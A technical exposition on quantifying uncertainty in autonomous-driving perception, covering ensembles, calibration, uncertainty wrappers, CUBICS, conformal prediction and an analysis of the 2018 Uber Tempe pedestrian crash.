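If member m of an ensemble gives class k the probability p_m(k), the ensemble's prediction is the average over all M members:

p̄(k) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(k)

Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads over the classes:

H(p) = −Σ_k p(k) log₂ p(k)

It is 0 if one class has all the probability, and 1 bit if two classes have half each. The entropy of the average prediction has two parts:

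H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I

The sum is the members' average entropy, which measures their individual uncertainty. The remainder, I, measures their disagreement. The table shows three cases with four members and two classes, "pedestrian" and "background".

| Members' probabilities for "pedestrian" | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
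| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Confident members that contradict each other point to a gap in the training data (epistemic uncertainty), while members that are all unsure point to a poor image (aleatoric uncertainty). The average is 50% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. In the last row, all four members are confident that there is no pedestrian. If there is one, neither the entropy nor the disagreement will show that they are all wrong.

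### Calibration and temperature scaling

A network is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among predictions with a confidence of 80%, about 80% should be correct. To measure the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort N predictions into groups of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_s (n_s / N) × |accuracy_s − confidence_s|

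Here n_s is the number of predictions in group s. Suppose a network makes 600 predictions with an average confidence of 95% and gets 90% of them right, and makes another 400 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 60% of them right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative. If a network classifies 90% of all images correctly and always reports 90% confidence, its ECE is zero, but a monitor cannot use any confidence threshold to separate its errors from its correct outputs.

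Neural networks are often overconfident. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a number T before applying softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Developers choose T using labeled validation images. A value above 1 lowers the confidence but leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged, so the network makes as many errors as before.

Temperature scaling can fail on new data, as the invented logits for a car and a deer in the section on driving benchmarks show. With T = 2, the softmax value for "car" falls from 99.3% to 90.0% for both the car and the deer. If the network correctly classifies 90% of familiar objects with such logits, it is now well calibrated on them. But 90% is still far too high for the deer, because T reflects only how often the network was right on familiar images.

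Ovadia and colleagues demonstrated the problem on ordinary photographs distorted in 16 ways at five strengths. Temperature scaling kept the ECE low for slight distortions but not for strong ones. Ensembles of ten networks performed best under strong distortions, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the size of a single network did not have the same effect. Even so, every method became less well calibrated as the distortions grew stronger.

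### SelfOracle: predicting when a simulated car leaves the road

A car needs the warning before an accident, and researchers can safely test in a simulator whether it comes in time. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) had three networks trained only in sunshine steer a car around three tracks at up to 30 mph. The team added darkness, rain, snow and fog, and recorded each time the car left the road or hit something.

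The SelfOracle monitor became the baseline for later work on ensembles. Like SMIRK, it uses the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. It averages the error over recent frames so that a single odd image does not trigger an alarm. To set the alarm threshold, its developers fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive values, to the errors from sunny drives and took the value that the error should exceed in only 5% or 1% of cases.

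An alarm counted as a successful prediction only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure. The table shows the results for the best-known version of SelfOracle, and gives false alarms as a share of the windows not followed by a failure.

| Planned false alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms in sunshine | False alarms in changed conditions |
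|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The threshold was about as reliable as planned in sunshine, but false alarms were two to five times as frequent as planned in bad weather. In good weather, false alarms in 4.6% of three-second windows amount to about 55 an hour. Stocco and colleagues mention a false alarm rate of 1% next to the 77% in their introduction, but their results table pairs the 77% with 4.6%.

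SelfOracle predicted failures six seconds ahead almost as well as it did closer to the failure. Stocco and colleagues advise caution about this result because they designed the weather on their tracks to worsen gradually. SelfOracle may have detected only the heavy rain, which lasted for a while before causing a failure, rather than any sign of the failure itself.

### Ensembles against dropout and SelfOracle

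In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Grewal, Tonella and Stocco compared SelfOracle with dropout and ensembles on simulator recordings containing 265 failures. One set of recordings showed extreme weather and darkness, and a second showed milder weather. In the third, networks with deliberately introduced training faults drove in sunshine.

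The ensemble members were copies of DAVE-2, a small steering network designed by NVIDIA. DAVE-2 outputs a steering angle rather than class probabilities, so the team used the variance of the members' angles as the uncertainty score. They took the highest score in each one-second window and checked whether it exceeded the threshold one, two or three seconds before a failure. At 30 mph, a car covers about 40 metres in three seconds.

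| Monitor | Failures predicted 1 s before | Failures predicted 3 s before | Correct alarms, all sets | Correct alarms, extreme conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 83% | 37% | 22% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 84% | 78% | 42% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 84% | 96% | 100% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 64% | 60% | 72% |

Ensembles predicted more failures than SelfOracle, and overall a larger share of their alarms was correct. Dropout predicted nearly as many failures as ensembles but raised far more false alarms. Using 128 passes was no better than using 32.

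Grewal and colleagues write in their abstract that ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, even with relatively few members. This is inconsistent with their results for extreme conditions, where more than half of the alarms from ensembles of five and ten networks were false. They also say in one place that they based the false alarm count on sunny drives, and in another that they based it on anomalous conditions. A carmaker would need to know which is correct, since false alarms in sunshine affect far more journeys.

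The comparison probably overstates the performance of all the monitors, because the team reported each one's results at the threshold that worked best on the test recordings. Ensembles were the least sensitive to the threshold and did well at every one tried.

A more basic limitation is that the failures were recorded for an earlier study, while the ensemble members were newly trained networks. Grewal and colleagues kept only members that could drive several laps without a mistake. The results therefore show that disagreement among these networks rises shortly before a different network leaves the road, but not how often an ensemble detects an error that its own members share.

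### The confidence of object detectors

A lane-keeping model produces one steering angle per image, whereas an object detector produces a varying number of boxes. The detector's calibration error, D-ECE, uses the same formula as ECE but replaces accuracy with precision, the share of predicted boxes that match a real object.

Missed objects have no box, so they do not affect D-ECE. Suppose ten pedestrians are ahead and the detector draws five boxes, each with a confidence of 80%. If four of the boxes are correct, its D-ECE is zero, even though it missed six pedestrians.

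In new driving conditions, missed objects can be more common than wrong detections. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites work by Oksuz and colleagues in which a detector missed 58% of the objects in an unfamiliar driving dataset, while only 13% of its boxes were wrong.

Calibrated confidence would still help developers decide which boxes to keep. If they accept λ false boxes to avoid one miss, discarding a box that is real with probability p has an expected cost of λp, and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p. As Taylor and colleagues show, the car should therefore keep the box if

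p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ).

For λ = 9, the limit is 10%. If the detector is underconfident in the dark and assigns 6% to a pedestrian box whose true probability is 30%, the rule wrongly discards the box.

Taylor and colleagues measured how much the right confidence threshold depends on driving conditions. They set a YOLOv8 detector's threshold so that it missed at most 20% of objects on clear days in BDD100K. With the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Lowering the threshold brought the misses at night back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image.

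### Recalibration on nuScenes

In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) compared ways of calibrating a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes, and also tested the detectors on copies of the data with ten kinds of artificial corruption. One method, isotonic regression, fits a rising step curve that converts the detector's confidence into observed precision. The team's own version adds a kind of OOD score to the calibration, based on how common an object's internal features were in the training data. The table gives D-ECE in percentage points, with separate corrections for each object class.

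| Method | Camera, original data | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, original data | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Ensemble of six | 9.1 | – | 16.0 | – |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic regression with OOD score | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Calibration on familiar data still helped on corrupted data, but the remaining error more than doubled for the camera and almost quadrupled for lidar. The OOD score made little difference here, but when the team trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, the score reduced the error from 5.1 to 3.6 points.

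The ensemble was no better calibrated than a single detector, and it detected objects less accurately. The camera detector's mean average precision fell from 38.3% to 33.2%. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this drop to merging, the step in which software matches boxes from different members that belong to the same object. In crowded scenes, the software tends to combine neighbouring traffic cones or barriers into one. The ensembles in the steering experiments did not have this problem because each member produced a single number.

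### Uncertainty about position

A detector can classify an object correctly but misplace its bounding box, so it needs a separate uncertainty for position. It can output a standard deviation along with each coordinate. If the standard deviation is 0.5 metres and errors follow a normal distribution, the true coordinate should lie within 0.82 metres of the estimate in 90% of cases.

Beemelmanns and colleagues compared the expected and actual shares for all such intervals, from 0% to 100%. They call the average gap the miscalibration area, and it cannot exceed 50 points if every interval is too narrow. For the camera detector's object positions, the ensemble had a gap of 28.9 points, mainly because it was overconfident. A single network trained to estimate its own standard deviation had a gap of 4.4 points, which the team's calibration reduced to 1.5. On corrupted data, the gap rose to 3.5.

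A plausible explanation for the ensemble's poor result is that the spread of its members' boxes measures only their disagreement, not the uncertainty they share. If fog or distance causes all the members to make the same error, the spread stays small.

These figures cover only boxes whose centre was close enough to a real object to count as a match, which meant within two metres in the team's main setting. They exclude objects that the detector missed or placed five metres away.

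### Computing cost

An ensemble of five needs about five times the calculations of one network. This hardly mattered in the steering experiments, where five copies of DAVE-2 took 2.5 milliseconds per image on a desktop processor and 50 took 17.7. Each copy occupies less than 5 megabytes, and the processor ran the copies in parallel. Dropout with 32 passes took 13.6 milliseconds, longer than the ensemble of five, but it needed less memory than the ensemble of 50.

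Object detectors are much larger. If one detector takes 22 milliseconds per image, about as long as SMIRK's whole processing chain, five runs in succession take 110 milliseconds, which is longer than the 100 milliseconds between images at ten images per second. A carmaker would have to install more computing power, use smaller networks or check only some of the images.

Researchers are looking for substitutes for ensembles that need less computation. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) presents one for detectors based on DETR, a design that starts from a set of learned object candidates. Combined with dropout, the method outperformed ordinary ensembles on some measures with much less computation. The OOD score in the nuScenes comparison also needs only one detector. The simpler of its two versions added 0.6 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card and was almost as accurate as the other.

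### How often members share a mistake

An ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members make with confidence. Suppose that two members each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. With a correlation of ρ between the misses, the probability is

q² + ρ × q × (1 − q),

where q is each member's miss rate. A correlation of 0.3 is enough to raise it to about one in 330.

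Ensemble members trained on the same data with the same design are unlikely to be independent. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) gives evidence that simple networks using the same sensor's data do not generally reach the very low correlation that a redundancy argument needs. The paper suggests training networks to fail on different inputs. In the experiment by Schwaiger and colleagues, adding a second detector of the same type likewise exposed few of the first person detector's misses.

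In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) trained ensembles of four lidar networks to find cars, and accepted a detection only if at least three members contributed a box. The table shows their figures for how many accepted detections were wrong.

| Data | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 34% (near) | 76% (far) |
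| nuScenes | 19% (near) | 51% (far) |
| nuScenes | 33% (clear weather) | 42% (rain) |

The count includes boxes that overlapped too little with a real car and boxes on real cars that nobody had labelled. Each member could also contribute boxes with a confidence as low as 10%. Still, a majority vote alone was clearly a weak filter.

The remaining disagreement was still useful. On KITTI, disagreement about a box's position and size separated wrong from correct detections with an AUROC of 0.92 at close range and 0.85 further away. On nuScenes, the AUROC was only 0.73 and 0.66, respectively.

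A good AUROC did not guarantee that a threshold would keep working when conditions changed. Using clear-weather data from nuScenes, Patel and Jung chose a threshold on the members' combined confidence to keep the average share of wrong detections per frame below 10%. The share was 9% in clear weather but 17% in rain, although the AUROC was slightly higher in rain. When they aimed for 1%, the thresholds that met this limit in a new condition accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, so the car would have missed most of the vehicles that the ensemble had found.

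These results treat successive frames as independent, which overstates the evidence. Patel and Jung calculate that, for each condition, a 1% limit would require at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, 24 of them in daytime rain.

The vote also affects missed cars. After it, 14% of the labelled cars in KITTI and 60% in nuScenes had no matching detection, although the nuScenes labels include distant and hidden cars and the team had trained its networks for only half the usual time. The merging rule added to the misses because it started from one member's boxes, so the ensemble missed any car that member missed, even if the other three had found it. Patel and Jung therefore call for a separate target for missed objects, which developers would have to test in the same conditions as the limit on wrong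 detections.

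## Uncertainty wrappers and CUBICS: failure probabilities with statistical bounds

Hardware engineers calculate the remaining risk from a failure rate and diagnostic coverage. Neither an ensemble's disagreement nor calibrated confidence gives them such a rate for a neural network. Some research groups therefore estimate how often a network is wrong in each kind of situation and how far off that estimate could be. Their results come closest to a hardware failure rate, although they are probabilities per image or per object, not per hour.

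### How an uncertainty wrapper works

*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced a wrapper that treats the network as a black box and adds to each output an upper limit on the probability that the output is wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes the wrapper's parts. All four researchers worked at Fraunhofer IESE, a software engineering institute in Kaiserslautern.

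1. Engineers list factors that make the task harder, such as rain, darkness, a dirty lens or a distant object. The car must be able to measure each one, for instance with a rain sensor.
2. An algorithm learns a decision tree from labelled images. It splits the images by the factor that best separates correct outputs from wrong ones, then splits each part again. One branch might contain pedestrians more than 15 metres away in rain at night.
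3. Engineers run new images through the tree and count the errors in each final branch. These calibration images must be representative of the operational design domain (ODD).
4. For each branch, they convert the count into an upper confidence bound on the error rate.
5. A separate scope model estimates the probability that the car is outside the conditions that the images represent.

Suppose that a branch contains 2,000 calibration images and the network made 4 errors on them. The observed error rate is 0.2%, but a worse network could have been lucky. The upper bound U at 99.9% confidence is the error rate at which four or fewer errors would occur in only one sample in 1,000:

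Σ_{k=0}^{4} C(2000, k) × U^k × (1 − U)^(2000−k) = 0.001

The solution is U ≈ 0.74%, almost four times the observed rate. At 95% confidence, the bound would be 0.46%. A branch with only 200 images and no errors has a bound of 3.4% at 99.9% confidence, so engineers cannot keep splitting the tree without collecting more data. The 99.9% confidence level applies to each branch separately, so in a tree with 50 branches, the probability that at least one bound is too low could be about 5%.

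The last step adds the probability q that the car is out of scope. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, assume the worst, namely that the network always fails there:

error probability ≤ U × (1 − q) + q

With U = 0.74% and q = 0.5%, the result is 1.24%.

A car could drive normally when the current branch has a low bound and slow down when it has a high one. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* lists higher availability as a benefit, because the car does not always have to assume the worst case.

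The tree's bounds can change abruptly between similar inputs. Pedestrians at 14.9 and 15.1 metres, for example, may fall into different branches with very different bounds. Gerber and colleagues compared the tree with five smoother models, using about 400,000 simulated pedestrian detections for calibration and as many for testing. They measured the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted error probability and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct output), so lower is better. A random forest, which averages many trees, scored 0.119, slightly better than the single tree's 0.122. But the part of the score caused by understating the error rate rose from less than 0.000001 for the single tree to 0.059 for the forest. The other four models understated the error rate even more, so the single tree is the better choice for a safety argument.

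### Traffic signs over ten frames

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues extended the wrapper to sequences of frames. They used 1,307 image series from German roads, each showing one traffic sign as a car approached it. They added rain, haze, dirt, motion blur and other defects to the images, in combinations based on German weather records and street locations.

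The network misclassified 7.89% of individual images. A majority vote over all frames so far reduced the average error rate to 5.57%, and to 3.69% by the tenth frame. Estimating the vote's error probability was harder. Because errors in successive frames are correlated, multiplying the frames' error probabilities greatly understated the error rate in the experiment, while using the highest probability from any frame usually overstated it.

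Groß and colleagues instead gave the decision tree information about the sequence, such as how many earlier frames agreed with the current vote. This reduced the Brier score from 0.066 for single frames to 0.036. For 65.9% of the test cases, the wrapper gave an upper bound of 0.72% on the error probability, with 99.9% confidence. A car that passed 20 signs an hour could still misread one about every seven hours if this bound applied to each sign.

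Even that bound is probably too optimistic. The calibration images came from only 392 of the filmed approaches, each copied 28 times with different weather. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 samples per branch and apparently counted every image as a sample, but images of the same sign are not independent tests. Even if all 392 approaches fell into one branch with no errors, that many independent tests would support a bound no lower than 1.7%. The team also left out the scope model and tested only images within the intended scope.

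### CUBICS: one estimate for each situation

In an uncertainty wrapper, an algorithm finds the groups of similar images. In *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), engineers define the groups themselves and keep updating the estimates with data from operation. CUBICS works in five steps.

1. Engineers choose context factors and combine their values into situations. Rain or no rain, strong or weak wind, and day or night give eight situations.
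2. For each situation, they write a safety contract. It pairs an assumption about the context with a guarantee, such as "the detector does not miss a pedestrian".
3. They count the successes r and failures s in that situation and convert them into an opinion, a term from subjective logic, which is a way of calculating with incomplete evidence. The opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u:

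   b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

For each situation, the method forms an opinion made up of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. The estimated success rate is b + a × u, where a is the rate assumed before any data, usually 0.5. If the car is unsure which situation it is in, the method divides the evidence between the possible situations. For example, with an 80% probability of rain and a 20% probability of dry weather, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 failures to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count. The method then weights each situation's opinion by how often the situation is expected to occur, which gives one overall opinion for the safety argument.

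In a simulation with eight known failure rates, the estimates approached the correct values over 5,000 steps. Herd and colleagues then applied CUBICS to YOLOv12, a recent object detector, on the BDD100K validation images. The table shows the results for detecting people.

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
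| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The failure in fog barely affects the overall recall because only 22 of almost 25,000 people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. Herd and colleagues got an overall recall of 65.3% both when they combined the separate opinions and when they pooled all the counts, but combining the opinions gave 21 times as much uncertainty.

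The separate results give an engineer reason to improve the network when recall is low with little uncertainty, and to collect more data or remove the situation from the ODD when uncertainty is high. Herd and colleagues also want the perception system's guarantee to serve as an assumption in the contract for the planning software, but they tested only a single component.

CUBICS reports an estimate and an uncertainty value rather than an upper bound like the wrapper's, but a bound can be calculated from the same counts. For fog at dawn or dusk, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 10% to 44%, assuming the 22 people were independent cases.

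Sharing evidence can also make a rare situation look safer than it is. Herd and colleagues tested this by assigning some of the clear daytime results to other situations. By their formulas, moving 1% of these results (about 42 people) to fog at dawn or dusk would raise the estimated recall there from 25% to 51%. The uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, making the higher estimate appear better supported, although they write that such mistakes increase uncertainty.

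The method has other practical limits. Every miss counts equally, whether the pedestrian is close and fully visible or distant and half hidden. Old observations never lose weight, so the estimate reacts slowly if the detector gets worse. The number of situations grows quickly with the number of factors, so ten factors with three values each give 59,049 situations.

### Updating a safety argument during operation

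*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) penalises failures more heavily than simple counting would, in order to react faster. Its example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks, which found 2,334 cones and missed 106 in design tests. These counts give a belief of 0.956 in the claim that the detector performs well enough. The researchers then added some uncertainty by hand to reflect doubts about the test data.

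During simulated drives, a monitor checks whether the detector has missed at least half of the nearby cones in each frame and groups the results into windows of ten frames. The update first adds each window's evidence to the claim, then applies a penalty that moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of violations. Without the penalty, a window with two violations would lower the original belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9551. The penalty makes belief drop visibly at once and recover slowly.

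This makes the number useful as an alarm for engineers or fleet operators, who could restrict the function or collect new training data. But the number no longer estimates how often the detector fails, so they can't use it in a risk calculation.

Confidence also depends on the choice of indicator. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, so confidence in it would rise. Confidence would rise even on an empty road, because frames without cones count as successes. The simulator provided the position of every cone, but a real car would need another source for this information.

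### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range of answers wide enough to include the correct one with a chosen probability, rather than the probability that one answer is wrong.

Suppose that a network estimates the distance to pedestrians. Developers compare its estimates with the true distances of 99 pedestrians from new data and sort the errors by size. For 90% coverage, they take the 90th smallest error, say 1.5 metres. The car then adds a margin of 1.5 metres on either side of each new estimate. In general, with n calibration errors and a permitted failure share α, the margin is the error at position

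⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up.

The guarantee requires the new pedestrian to be exchangeable with the 99 others, meaning that any order of the 100 would be equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it falls within the margin with at least 90% probability. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors. But the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. With only 99 pedestrians, about 6% of sets would produce a margin that covers less than 85% of new cases.

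It is also an average over all pedestrians. Suppose that nine out of ten are close to the car and the margin covers 95% of them, while it covers only 45% of the distant ones. The overall coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

The guarantee holds even though the margin is too small for more than half of the distant pedestrians. Developers can calibrate separately for near and distant pedestrians if they have enough examples of each. They can also divide each error by the network's uncertainty estimate, so that difficult cases get wider margins. This often helps but does not guarantee 90% for each group.

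*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and scaled margins for boxes in driving images. A box has four coordinates, so if each may fall outside its margin in 10% of cases, the guarantee for the whole box is 60%. A 90% guarantee would require a limit of 2.5% per coordinate. The table gives the results at 10% per coordinate. IoU here is the overlap between the true box and the enlarged box, so a higher value means a tighter fit.

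| Dataset | Boxes covered, fixed / scaled | IoU, fixed / scaled |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% / 72% | 75% / 80% |
| BDD100K | 74% / 72% | 43% / 46% |
| CODA | 72% / 70% | 45% / 51% |

Scaled margins fitted better but had slightly lower coverage. Ries and colleagues describe CODA as a test under changed conditions because they had trained that detector on BDD100K. But they drew the calibration and test data at random from the same dataset each time, so the conditions were new for the detector but not for the calibration. The result does not show how margins calibrated on BDD100K would perform on CODA.

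Conformal prediction can also produce a set of classes, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", so that the car can prepare for either. On KITTI, sets designed for 99% coverage contained the correct class in 99.85% of cases and averaged 1.8 classes. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, found that wrappers gave more reliable error probabilities for single answers than conformal prediction did. Combining the two methods produced the best prediction sets, and their coverage also held up best in particular conditions.

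None of this covers a pedestrian for whom the detector draws no box. A related method, conformal risk control, limits the average share of missed objects by lowering the detector's confidence threshold. If R is the average share missed on n calibration images, developers choose the highest threshold for which

n / (n + 1) × R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Taylor and colleagues used this method for the night-time thresholds described in the previous section. They also tested it on DAWN, a collection of about 1,000 traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. With a 20% limit on missed objects and a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25% of the objects in fog. Separate thresholds kept the share at about 19% in every kind of weather, with 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. But the car has to recognise the weather to use them, and the team's camera-based estimators could not reliably identify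 fog. No threshold could reduce the share of missed objects below 11% to 18%, because the detector produced no usable box for those objects.

### Situations that nobody sampled

All these numbers hold only for conditions like those in the calibration data. If a town puts up signs in a new design, a wrapper will still assign a close, clean sign seen in daylight to the branch with the lowest error probability, and output that same probability. CUBICS has no situation defined for conditions its engineers did not anticipate, and a new condition also violates the exchangeability assumption of conformal prediction.

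The wrapper's developers answer this problem with the scope check. Kläs and colleagues show how it would fit into a safety case for recognising stop signs. The probability that the network misses a sign without a warning must not exceed 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence. The table shows the largest upper bound allowed from testing as they add each consideration.

| Included in the calculation | Permitted bound on missed signs in testing |
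|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.20% |
| A 0.05% chance of being out of scope | 0.15% |
| A monitor that catches some of the misses | 0.21% |
| A position check for leaving Germany | 0.25% |

In the first row, the network must miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 signs, or fewer than 64 if 0.1% of the test labels could be wrong.

The monitor in the third row catches 85 of 200 misses, or 42.5%, but Kläs and colleagues credit it with only 30%, the lower confidence bound. That figure is similar in form to diagnostic coverage, but it is only half of the 60% that counts as low coverage under ISO 26262. The formula also has no term for false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every image would get full credit.

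The 0.05% in the second row is partly expert judgement, because test data cannot show how often a car will meet conditions the data do not include. If the true figure were 0.2%, the out-of-scope cases alone would use up the whole target before the position check.

Kläs and colleagues include a number for the position check in their calculation because developers can estimate how often cars cross the border and how reliably satellite positioning detects it. They include none for more advanced OOD detectors. Developers can measure such a detector's false alarms on familiar data, but they cannot measure what share of out-of-scope inputs it catches because they have no representative sample of those inputs. Kläs and colleagues still recommend installing these detectors as a last line of defence.

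## The 2018 Tempe crash and uncertainty in tracking, fusion and planning

Uncertainty wrappers and conformal prediction attach a probability or a margin to a perception output. This number makes a car safer only if the tracking, forecasting and planning software uses it. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg although its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her and did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

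### The last six seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s) on a street-lit road in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. In the table, "other" means an unknown object.

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
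| 5.6 s | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 s | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
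| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It then held back braking for one second. Uber was concerned about false alarms and had built in this delay to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

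After that second, the software still did not brake hard. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², increasing by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If braking within these limits could not prevent a collision, the software would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake fully to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

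Within Uber's braking limits, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. To stop before reaching Herzberg, the car would have had to start braking while the software still predicted that she was a bicycle staying in the next lane.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The operator was streaming a video on a phone, and an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

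### Information that the planner did not receive

The changing labels showed that the software could not reliably classify Herzberg, but the planner used a predicted path that depended only on the latest label. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes the rules for predicting paths. The software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from measured movement and only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

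Each time the software relabeled the pedestrian, it also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Those positions would have shown an object moving steadily across the road. The radar had estimated her speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with an unknown speed. It then took the unknown speed to be zero and predicted that she would stay where she was.

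The investigation does not show whether an OOD detector would have raised an alarm. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally encountered people crossing between junctions, though a person pushing a bicycle at night may still have been rare in the training data. An alarm would have helped only if the car had responded to it, and this car delayed braking even after its software had predicted a collision.

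The Volvo's built-in emergency brake might have helped, but Uber's system switched it off, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the brake prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the system identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at a distance of 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber had changed several things by then, so the simulation does not show how much keeping the tracking history would have helped on its own.

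Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in hard braking caused by false emergencies. The delay had evidently reduced safety and was not needed to keep false alarms tolerable, at least with the newer software.

### A Kalman update with the wrong variance

A tracker links successive detections of the same object to estimate its position and speed. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts where the object should be and then corrects the prediction with the next measurement. In one dimension, let x be the predicted position with variance P, and z the measured position with variance R. The update is:

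K = P / (P + R)

new position = x + K × (z − x)

new variance = (1 − K) × P

The gain K sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. Suppose the filter predicts that a pedestrian is 1 metre from the edge of the car's path, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The detector measures the distance as 2 metres. Its errors also have a standard deviation of 1 metre, but in the second row of the table it reports a standard deviation of only 0.2 metres.

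| Detector's stated deviation | K | New position | Deviation given by the filter | Actual deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.50 | 1.50 m | 0.71 m | 0.71 m |
| 0.2 m | 0.96 | 1.96 m | 0.20 m | 0.96 m |

In the first case, the filter gives a 1.7% probability that the pedestrian is already in the car's path. In the second, the probability is practically zero, although the estimate is less accurate.

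The mistake also affects the next frame. A tracker usually assigns a detection to a known object only if the detection is close enough to the object's predicted position, for example within three standard deviations of the expected difference. If the pedestrian hardly moves between frames, this limit is 3.7 metres in the first case and 0.84 metres in the second. With the detector's actual errors, more than half of the correct detections would fall outside the smaller limit. The tracker could then start a new track without a history, as Uber's software did after each change of label.

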